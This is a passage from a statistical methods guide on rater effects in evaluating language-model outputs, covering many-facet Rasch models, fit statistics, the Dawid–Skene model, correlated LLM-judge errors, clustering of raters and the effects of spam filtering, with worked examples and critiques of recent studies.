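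With a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, but agreement can't be measured when each document has only one rating. Riley and colleagues also tried z-scores, which subtract a rater's mean from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most when documents were poorly assigned to raters. Dividing the work equally among raters made rankings more stable for German but less stable for Chinese, which the researchers attribute to the Chinese raters' greater disagreement about individual documents. They acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

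### The many-facet Rasch model

When the assignment is uneven, or when researchers want to study the raters themselves, they can estimate quality and severity together. A common choice for ordered scores is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it for tests of how well people work with AI. For model outputs, the formula is

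log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the chance that a rater gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of the score just below it. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the output.
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion. Outputs may find it harder to score well for completeness than for fluency, for example.
- ρ, the severity of the rater.
- τ_k, the threshold for score k. When θ − δ − ρ equals τ_k, the rater is equally likely to give k and k − 1.

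All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

Suppose that a five-point scale has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and that δ is 0. The expected scores from an average rater and a strict one are then:

| Quality of the output | Average rater (severity 0) | Strict rater (severity 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
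| 4 | 4.92 | 4.48 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| −2 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 0.44 |

The same severity lowers the score of a middling output by 1.74 points but lowers scores near the ends of the scale by only 0.44. The gap between A and D narrows in the same way at the bottom of the scale. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not account for these differences.

The thresholds can be the same for everyone or different for each rater. With separate thresholds, a wide spread is a sign of centrality, because a rater who avoids 1s and 5s has a very low threshold for moving from 1 to 2 and a very high one for moving from 4 to 5. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses this spread as its index of centrality, although another passage in the paper reverses the direction.

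### Overlap between raters

The statistical model can separate severity from quality only if the ratings connect the raters to one another. Suppose raters A and B score only language model X's outputs, while D and E score only language model Y's. If Y's outputs were all one logit better and D and E were both one logit stricter, the predicted scores would not change. So if Y scores lower than X, the ratings can't show whether its outputs are worse or its raters were harsher.

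Two raters' severity can be compared even if they share no outputs, as long as other raters link them through a chain of shared outputs. Riley and colleagues' German raters worked in overlapping groups of three, with one person changing from each batch of documents to the next, so the ratings connected all seven. Their Chinese raters worked in two separate groups of three. Both groups scored every system, so the split did not undermine the systems' ranking, but an apparent difference in severity between the groups could equally have come from a difference between their documents. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, and warn that several ratings per output are not enough if groups of raters never overlap.

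Even with good overlap, the model estimates severity only relative to the panel. If all five raters in the example became more generous by the same amount, their estimated severities would stay the same, so the model can't detect a bias the whole panel shares. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that severity can also drift over time, which a single estimate per rater would hide.

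### Erratic and overly predictable raters

Once researchers have fitted the model, it gives an expected score and a variance for every rating. Two statistics compare these with a rater's actual scores:

outfit = average of (score − expected)² / variance

infit = sum of (score − expected)² / sum of variances

Both fit statistics are close to 1 if the rater varies as much as the model predicts. Higher values mean the rater is erratic, and lower values mean the rater is too predictable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional acceptable range of 0.5 to 1.5.

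Outfit is much more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected scores. Suppose the average rater in the table above scores 50 outputs, nearly all of them middling, but gives a 2 to the one with a quality of 4. That score adds about 2.2 to the rater's outfit but only 0.2 to the infit. A high outfit with a normal infit may therefore reflect one slip, while a high infit suggests a more persistent problem.

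The invented table is too small for a reliable Rasch analysis, but the model used earlier for the intraclass correlation, which adds an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and a residual, gives a rough equivalent. Dividing each rater's squared residuals by the panel's average gives 0.67 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.45 for C, 0.19 for D and 3.12 for E. D is the strictest rater but has the smallest residuals, because the rater effect already accounts for severity. C and D look too predictable only because E raises the average. Without E, all four values are between 0.81 and 1.06. Because one erratic rater can make careful raters look suspicious, it's worth recalculating the statistics without the worst-fitting rater.

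Very low infit values can mean that a rater gives nearly the same score on every criterion. They also occur when a language model answers in place of people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared a model's simulated survey answers with real ones. Infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 questions for the model, and between 0.80 and 1.27 on all 14 for people. These statistics describe survey questions rather than raters, but the low values similarly mean that the simulated answers were too regular.

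Fit statistics don't explain why a rater like E is unusual, but grouping raters by their patterns of scores is one way to investigate further.

### OpenAI's summarisation ratings, corrected for severity

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. For summaries scored by two raters, quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

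Three raters were mostly lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe ones, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others. The ranking of the models depended on the method:

| Method | Order of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Average score | T5, a model trained on news summaries, the larger model trained on human feedback |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, the larger human-feedback model, the news-summary model |
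| Many-facet Rasch model | Two human-feedback models, T5, the news-summary model |

In the last version, the two human-feedback models also scored higher than the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked weak only because their raters were harsh or avoided the ends of the scale.

There are reasons to doubt that explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each source, because a joint model with a term for the source could not be estimated. Each fit measures a rater's severity only relative to the other raters of that source. The paper describes no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale, so a quality of 1 logit may mean something different for each source. Part of the reordering also happened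 before the rater terms were added, when the second and third models swapped places.

The reanalysis is good evidence that the raters used the scale differently and that rater 10's scores needed investigating, but weak evidence that the human-feedback models wrote better summaries than people did. A stronger test would fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater across all 19 sources, and then average the estimated quality of each source's summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

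### High agreement on a scale that doesn't work

Rasch models can also reveal faults in a rating scale that agreement coefficients miss. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social-media comments written by people. The models answered ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech scale, which its developers had calibrated using ratings from 11,143 people.

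On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before. The language models' thresholds followed no general order for three questions, including whether a comment called for violence, and had a single step out of order for at least two others. When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the answer between them is never the most likely for any comment, so the five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", didn't work as five steps. Alpha for the violence question was still 0.758, because raters who all jump from one end of a scale to the other agree with one another.

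The comparison is not exact, because Sachdeva and Boudol calculated alpha on 70 comments and the thresholds on 5,990. The problem is also not specific to language models. The human calibration also reduces the violence question to two categories, because that made the scale work better. Human ratings of model outputs could have the same problem, for example if hardly anyone used the 3 on a five-point scale, and a high alpha would not rule it out.

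All nine language models were more likely than the median person to label comments as hateful, but a single severity estimate for each model hid large differences between questions. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more often than their overall severity predicted, and were mostly less likely to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models labelled it a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labelled it a call for genocide.

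Severity also depended on question order. Reversing the order made GPT-OSS 120B much stricter, dividing its odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 1.84. Researchers should therefore be careful about reusing a severity estimate after changing the questionnaire.

### Do people and LLM judges find the same outputs hard to judge?

Cong and colleagues compared people with LLM judges using the residuals from a Rasch analysis. Eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight models scored each of 1,600 SummEval summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's scores and the LLMs' scores. For each summary and criterion, they calculated "residual hardness", the average distance between the actual scores and the Rasch model's predictions.

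Human raters' and LLM judges' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.09. When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while that for hardness stayed at 0.09. They conclude that LLM judges can rank summaries much as people do and still have difficulty rating different cases.

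The conclusion may be right, but the low correlation is not enough to establish it. An average distance based on three or eight raters is noisy, and noise lowers correlations. A comparison of human raters with each other is missing. If residual hardness measured from half of the human raters barely predicted residual hardness measured from the other half, we could conclude little about LLM judges from a correlation of 0.09.

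Cong and colleagues found that consistency with the source article was hard for LLM judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for LLM judges in 35% and for people in 57%. They called a case hard if its difficulty was above the median for its own group, so half of each group's cases had to be hard, and a higher share on one criterion had to be balanced by lower shares elsewhere. The results therefore show that consistency is harder than the other criteria for these judges, but not that coherence is easier for them than for people. The researchers also forced the thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have detected the fault that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

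### The Dawid–Skene model

The Rasch model is for ordered scores. For categories such as pass and fail, researchers often use a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists the chance of each answer for each true label. With two categories, two numbers determine the whole table. Sensitivity is the chance that the rater passes an output that should pass, and specificity is the chance that the rater fails one that should fail.

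Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the two steps, which in words are:

1. Estimate the labels. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to the overall share of label k, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if k is true.
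2. Estimate the raters. A rater's chance of answering j when k is true is the total probability of k over the items they labelled j, divided by the total probability of k over all the items they labelled.

The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The example table illustrates one round, with a score of 3 or more again counting as a pass. The first guess at the true labels is the majority verdict, which passes outputs 1 to 4 and fails outputs 5 and 6. With so few outputs, A and B would appear to make no mistakes, so the calculation adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to each count. For example, A passed all four outputs that the majority passed, so A's sensitivity is 5/6.

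| Rater | Passed, of the 4 majority passes | Failed, of the 2 majority fails | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Output 4 has passes from A, B and E and fails from C and D. Two thirds of the first labels were passes, so the weights are

pass: 2/3 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33 × 0.50 × 0.67 = 0.051

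fail: 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.009

The probability that output 4 should pass is 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.009), or about 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 for outputs 1 to 3, and 0.03 for outputs 5 and 6. The next round would use these probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

None of the six labels has changed, but the model's label can differ from the majority's. If C, D and E passed a seventh output and A and B failed it, the probability of a pass would be 0.32, because A and B have been more accurate. A pass from E counts slightly against an output, since E is more likely to pass a bad output (0.75) than a good one (0.67).

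The Dawid–Skene model is most useful when raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three raters per item who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. But the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, which favours the model, and gains on real data are usually smaller.

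*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six crowd-labelled datasets with known answers, none of which consist of model outputs. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene with item difficulty |
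|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Small photographs, many labels each | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Small photographs, few labels each | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |

Dawid–Skene helped most where the majority was often wrong. It made no real difference with 51 labels per photograph, and did slightly worse than majority vote with three labels.

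### Where Dawid–Skene fails

In the basic model, a rater is equally likely to be right about every item with the same true label. If five raters are each right 80% of the time on every item, all five will be right on 33% of items. But if half the items are easy (99% right) and half are hard (61% right), the average is still 80%, and all five will be right on 52%. The basic model therefore predicts too many split votes when items vary in difficulty.

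Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, found exactly this in dentists' readings of X-rays and crowd workers' judgements about pairs of sentences. They propose adding a difficulty for each item:

log-odds of a correct answer = rater's ability − item's difficulty

with separate abilities for items that should pass and items that should fail. An alternative called GLAD multiplies the rater's ability by the item's easiness instead. Adding difficulty made Han and colleagues' model fit the X-ray data. For the sentence pairs, none of their 18 models reproduced the pattern of votes per item properly, and adding difficulty to Dawid–Skene did not improve its predictions of held-out ratings.

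Dawid–Skene is also poorly suited to quality that varies continuously. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine LLM judges, points out that the model treats each rating category as a separate class of items. The model therefore cannot represent an output whose quality is halfway between a 3 and a 4.

Two opposite solutions also fit the ratings equally well. If every true label switched and every rater's error rates switched with them, the model would predict the same votes. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most raters are right, and Han and colleagues enforce something similar by requiring each rater's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. At exactly 1, the rater's answers don't depend on the item. E's sum is 0.92, which breaks the rule. Either way, the method assumes that the majority is usually right, and Wullschleger and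 colleagues warn that it can underrate people with valid minority views.

Dawid–Skene fails most seriously when raters make the same mistakes, because it treats their votes as independent given the true label. Suppose that passes and fails are equally common, that three raters are each right 80% of the time, and that a fourth is right 90% of the time. The three pass an output and the fourth fails it. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of a pass are 4 × 4 × 4 / 9, or about 7 to 1. But if the three always vote alike, perhaps because they learned the task from the same person, their votes together provide only as much evidence as one vote. The odds in favour of a pass are then 4 to 9, so the output should probably fail.

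*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which two of three LLM judges share training data and prompts. A model that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when given the judges' true error rates. The problem is worse in practice because Dawid–Skene has to estimate those rates from the votes, so it overestimates the accuracy of raters who repeat one another's mistakes and underestimates that of a better rater who disagrees with them.

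Among LLM judges the effect can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With an r of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18. The calculation needs items with known answers, so it can't be done from the votes alone. Human panels may be more varied, but raters who share a trainer or a set of guidelines can also share errors, and Dawid–Skene would then be too confident in their labels.

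## Finding outlying raters by clustering, and deciding whether to keep them

An outlying rater is one whose pattern of scores lies far from the rest of the panel, whatever the reason. Fit statistics can identify such raters, but they compare each rater with the whole panel, so they don't show whether two unusual raters are unusual in the same way. Clustering does, because it measures the distance between every pair of raters and groups those who are close together. It doesn't show why a rater is unusual, and a researcher needs other evidence of the reason before removing anyone.

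### Measuring the distance between raters

The starting point is a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. The most common distance between two rows, x and y, is the Euclidean distance:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_n − y_n)²)

In the invented example, A's row is 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, D's is 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and E's is 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3. D and E both look distant from A, at 4.1 and 4.8. But most of D's distance comes from severity, and the researcher can remove that part by first centring the scores, which means subtracting each rater's own average.

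| Pair of raters | Distance, raw scores | Distance, centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| A and D | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| A and E | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| C and D | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| D and E | 4.9 | 3.7 |

After centring, D is closer to C than A is, and only E stands apart.

A different choice of features can reverse the result. If the researcher describes each rater only by the mean and standard deviation of their scores, D is 1.4 from C but E is 0.5 from C, because C and E have the same average. Agreement coefficients can also be converted to distances. Kappa for passes and fails is 0.40 between A and D and −0.29 between A and E, and subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.60 and 1.29. Centred scores are suited to finding raters who rank outputs differently, and raw scores to finding any rater whose scores can't be substituted for a colleague's.

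Raters often score only some of the items, so researchers usually compare two raters on the items they share. They average the squared differences so that pairs with more items in common don't look further apart. This is unreliable when the overlap is small. For example, on outputs 3 and 4 alone, A's raw scores are one point from E's and two points from D's, so E looks like the closer match. Filling in each missing score with the item's average is also risky, because it makes a rater who skipped many items look typical. If two raters share no items, the researcher has to compare them using summary features, such as how often each passes an output, or a model that predicts how both would have rated the same items.

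A simpler method flags any score more than three standard deviations from the mean, without computing distances. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) reports that this rule flagged under 3% of people's ratings on most dimensions, and treats that as a sign of strong consistency. But the rule would flag only 0.27% of normally distributed scores, so a rate near 3% would be about ten times the expected rate. The rule can also fail to flag anyone. The 30 scores in the example have a mean of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 1.31, so an outlier would have to be below −1.0 or above 6.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Applying the rule to each output separately doesn't help with panels of ten or fewer raters, because no value in a sample that small can be three standard deviations from the sample's mean.

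### Forming groups and testing them

Hierarchical clustering starts with every rater alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. With centred scores and average distances between groups, A and B merge at a distance of 0.9, C and D merge at 1.2, the two pairs merge at 1.8, and E joins only at 4.3. The jump from 1.8 to 4.3 suggests a group of four and one outlier. With raw scores, D joins A, B and C at 3.8 and E joins at 4.6, so there is no obvious place to stop merging.

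The other common method, k-means, needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres among the raters, assigns each rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its raters, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

To choose k, researchers often compare silhouettes. If a is a rater's average distance from others in the same group, and b is the average distance from the nearest other group, then

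silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette value is near 1 for a rater deep inside a distinct group and near 0 for a rater on the border. A rater alone in a group counts as 0. For the centred scores, the average silhouette is 0.50 with two groups (A to D, and E) and 0.35 with three. For the raw scores, it is 0.34 with two groups and 0.35 with three, which is too close to tell whether D belongs with A, B and C.

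A high silhouette doesn't prove that groups exist. If raters are spread evenly from lenient to strict, with no groups, k-means with k set to 2 will cut the range in half, and the average silhouette will be about 0.63. A fairer test compares the observed silhouette with the value for simulated raters who vary continuously.

Real groups should also reappear when the items change. Researchers can test this by drawing items at random with replacement, clustering the raters again, and repeating this many times to see how often each pair of raters ends up together. Six outputs are too few for that, but leaving out one at a time gives some idea. With centred scores, E is always at least 2.6 from every other rater, and A to D are always within 2.0 of each other. But if the panel had scored only outputs 1 to 3, C would be 0.8 from E and 1.4 from B, and E would not look unusual. E differs from the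 others mainly in how it scores good outputs relative to bad ones, and a set of only good outputs can't reveal that difference.

### Clusters among real raters

Most of the evidence concerns raters of human-written text. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) clustered raters who had labelled texts in 18 languages for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. For tasks with one label per text, they calculated kappa for each pair of raters on the texts both had labelled, then ran k-means using 1 minus kappa as the distance. Eleven raters of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, formed groups of three, three and five. The researchers then trained a classifier on each group's labels. On most datasets, these classifiers together predicted the majority label better than either a single classifier trained on majority labels or a set of classifiers each trained on one rater's labels.

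This shows that grouping raters can be useful, but not that the groups hold different views. Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to the smallest number of raters per item, preferably an odd number, so the method would split a panel into three groups even if its members thought alike. Each group's classifier also had more training data than an individual rater's, which the researchers give as one reason for the improvement. Classifiers trained on random groups of raters would show how much of the improvement came from the extra data alone.

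*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) found three clusters among 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. The clustering used three features: how often a rater said yes, how often the rater agreed with the majority, and the entropy of the rater's answers.

| Cluster | Raters | Tweets called sexist | Agreement with the majority |
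|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

The average silhouette was 0.43, and gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict a rater's cluster. The clusters differ mainly in how readily people call a tweet sexist, so they may divide one continuous range rather than represent three distinct viewpoints. Entropy adds no information, since with two possible answers it depends only on how often the rater says yes. Among the Spanish raters, the silhouette was highest with two clusters, but one of them grouped people who said yes to 7% of tweets with people who said yes to 89%, so the researchers used three.

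The design makes the clusters even harder to interpret. The English raters worked in 58 separate groups of six, and each group labelled its own set of about 57 tweets. A rater whose group received more sexist tweets would therefore say yes more often without being stricter. One sign that this happened is that all six raters were in cluster 1 for 57 tweets, the equivalent of one group's set. If cluster membership were unrelated to the tweets, the chance of that happening in any of the 58 groups would be about 0.6%.

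Studies that cluster people by their ratings of model outputs are scarce. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, included two suitable collections: DICES, in which people judged the safety of conversations with a chatbot, and PRISM, in which people rated a chatbot's alternative responses. A language model read some of a rater's answers and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model learned to predict how a person with a given profile would rate any item. For each rater and each profile, the researchers calculated

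loss = −Σ log P(the rater's actual rating, given the item and the profile)

They then searched 100 candidate profiles for the set of two, four or eight that gave the lowest total loss when they assigned each rater to the best-fitting profile in the set. The second model can make a prediction for any item, so the raters do not need to have rated the same items.

On DICES, grouping raters into two clusters kept 60% of the information that a rater's own past answers provided for predicting new ones. One cluster's profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's described a sensitivity to potential harm. The main division on DICES therefore looks much like a difference in severity, as it does among the tweet raters. With four clusters, the profiles also covered matters such as whether context and intent count. The four clusters were spread almost evenly across demographic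 groups.

In the PRISM clusters, for example, some people liked simple answers and others liked nuanced and comprehensive ones. These groups differed in taste rather than severity, but the results were noisy, with about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, or fewer than six each on average.

Demographic groups are a poor substitute for clusters, at least on DICES. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports agreement within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender or race, on the 350-conversation version of the dataset. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the whole pool, so raters in the same group hardly agreed more than raters in general.

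In a small expert panel, an outlier is a single person. In *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), Lin, Pan and colleagues had three experts and four LLM judges score 72 AI-generated research ideas from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They compared raters by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. Experts 1 and 3 were close to each other and to GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. Expert 2 was close to Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and far from the other raters.

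Lin and colleagues conclude that expert 2 and Gemini evaluate ideas in a distinctly different way. Severity could also explain why the two form a pair, because the distance is based on absolute differences between scores, and they would pair up if both scored higher or lower than the rest. In the invented example, the Manhattan distance from A is 9 to D and 11 to E, so D again looks almost as unusual as E. Centring each rater's scores would show which explanation fits.

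Some panels have no outlier. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, alpha for the three pairs of human raters was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67. If one rater had been an outlier, the two pairs that included that rater would have had clearly lower alphas than the third, as happened with the communication experts who rated how well a reply showed understanding.

### The effect of removing a rater

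Removing E from the invented panel changes both the agreement and the results. Removing D changes the results but hardly affects agreement.

| | All five raters | Without E | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Mean of output 1 | 3.8 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| Mean of output 2 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Raters who pass output 4 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.70 would be the same whether E was clicking carelessly or was the only person to notice a serious error in output 1. In the second case, removing E would make the panel more reliable and its score for output 1 less accurate.

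Removing the rater who agrees least with the others almost always raises the panel's average pairwise agreement, as dropping contested items does, and can never lower it. A higher figure afterwards therefore isn't evidence that the filter worked.

Filtering by self-consistency avoids this circularity. In an early example, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), the researchers wanted ratings reliable enough to train a machine translation system. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from German into English, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. A quarter of the translations appeared twice, so the researchers could measure how well each student agreed with their own earlier answers.

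| Krippendorff's α between raters | Scores from 1 to 5 | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All raters, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.39 (5 of 14 kept) |
| All raters, without the most contested items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising the scores, which corrects for differences in severity and spread, raised agreement a little. Dropping the least self-consistent students raised it much more, which suggests that random error caused much of the disagreement, but this removed half of one panel and nearly two thirds of the other. Kreutzer and colleagues also chose the cut-offs from plots of agreement at every threshold, which can make the improvement look larger than it is.

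Self-consistent raters may still be judging the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person would pass any test that repeats items, and only a comparison between groups or a conversation about the criterion would reveal the different interpretation.

Filtering can also change many labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so it would not have averaged out. The shift in the averages supports this better than the flipped verdicts do, because losing any few raters can tip a nearly even vote. Removing the same number of raters at random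 would show how many verdicts flip for that reason alone.

### How spam filters distort ratings

Spam here means answers from people who want the payment without doing the task. Researchers often try to detect it from the labels alone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on two datasets in which earlier researchers had already identified the spammers. In DICES-350, the one that concerns model outputs, 123 people each rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were spammers. The other dataset is a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work marketplace, in which 207 people each answered 16 questions about their working experiences on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them were spammers.

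The study compared three ways of scoring a rater:

- The average of the rater's kappas with every other rater.
- CrowdTruth, which multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by their agreement with the combined label, and counts disagreement on ambiguous items less heavily.
- MACE, a statistical model in which every item has one right answer. On each item, a rater either gives that answer or picks one out of personal habit, and the score is the estimated chance of the former.

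For each method, Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring raters first and tracked what happened as they removed more. They also removed raters at random for comparison.

If nobody is removed, 84.6% of the DICES raters and 80.7% of the survey's respondents are classified correctly, because that many are genuine. Each spammer removed raises that percentage, and each genuine rater removed lowers it by the same amount. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody, so none had removed more spammers than genuine respondents at any point. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better as long as they removed less than 10% of the raters, and worked best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

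The filters also made the remaining labels on each item less varied, especially with CrowdTruth, and the average labels eventually drifted away from those of the genuine raters. On the survey, this drift stayed small until a filter had removed about 5% of people. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%. That protects minority opinions, but 5% of the DICES raters is six people, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would remain.

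Most spammers had patterns of answers that looked like anyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than genuine raters, because they kept giving the same answer. In tests with simulated spammers, all three methods worked well against those who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, all three methods failed on the survey, and only MACE succeeded on DICES. Such spammers will often match other people, and on a divisive question may match them more often than a careful rater with an unusual opinion does.

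Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, so the 5% limit may not hold elsewhere. The spam labels are also uncertain, because earlier researchers based them partly on the answers, along with attention checks and other records. If those researchers were looking for people who repeated one answer, the spammers they caught would be repetitive. But even if some labels are wrong, the simulations show that agreement is a poor test of whether someone did the task.

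### Telling careless, severe, confused and dissenting raters apart

A better test uses evidence that doesn't depend on agreement with the panel. The table lists what a researcher could expect from each type of rater, though a rater can fit more than one row.

| Type of rater | Items with known answers | Repeated items | Time spent | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | Close to chance | Inconsistent | Often very short | Missing or unrelated to the item |
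| Repeats one answer | Right only where that answer is right | Consistent | Often very short | The same text again and again |
| Severe | Right, except perhaps near the pass mark | Consistent | Normal | The usual faults, with larger penalties |
| Misread the scale or task | Wrong in a regular way | Consistent | Normal | Sensible, but at odds with the scores |
| Holds a minority view | Right | Consistent | Normal | Specific, with the same principle across items |

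Known-answer items revealed an outlying rater in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). Raters checked answers that a strict automatic scorer had marked wrong but a more flexible one had marked correct. Raters 1 and 2 agreed on only 84% of the outputs they both judged, with a kappa of 0.38, although AC1 was higher at 0.82. The researchers had mixed in control outputs that both scorers had marked wrong. Rater 1 accepted 1 of 23 of these as correct, while rater 2 accepted 12 of 27. A third rater then judged all the outputs rater 2 had judged, accepted none of the controls, and sided with rater 1 in 14 of the 16 disagreements.

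Rater 2 made errors in both directions, which points to guessing or inattention rather than simple leniency. A lenient rater would also have accepted more of the disputed answers, but the share judged correct was 95.3% with rater 2's verdicts and 98.1% when the third rater's verdicts replaced them.

Control items should have answers that no reasonable rater could dispute, or they will also flag raters who merely disagree with the others. There should be several of them, because a rater who guesses between pass and fail has a 25% chance of getting two right but only a 3% chance of getting five right. Raters acting in good faith sometimes fail a control item, so one wrong answer is weak grounds for exclusion.

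Response times can show that someone could not have read the item, but they reveal less about how a person judges. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested what helps a language model predict an individual's choices. In the study, 32 trained raters made 4,200 judgements, comparing pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data and choosing one or staying neutral. The researchers logged clicks and time spent, then had the raters watch a replay and explain their choices aloud. The language model received a few examples from one person and predicted that person's answers to new pairs.

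| Examples from the rater | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

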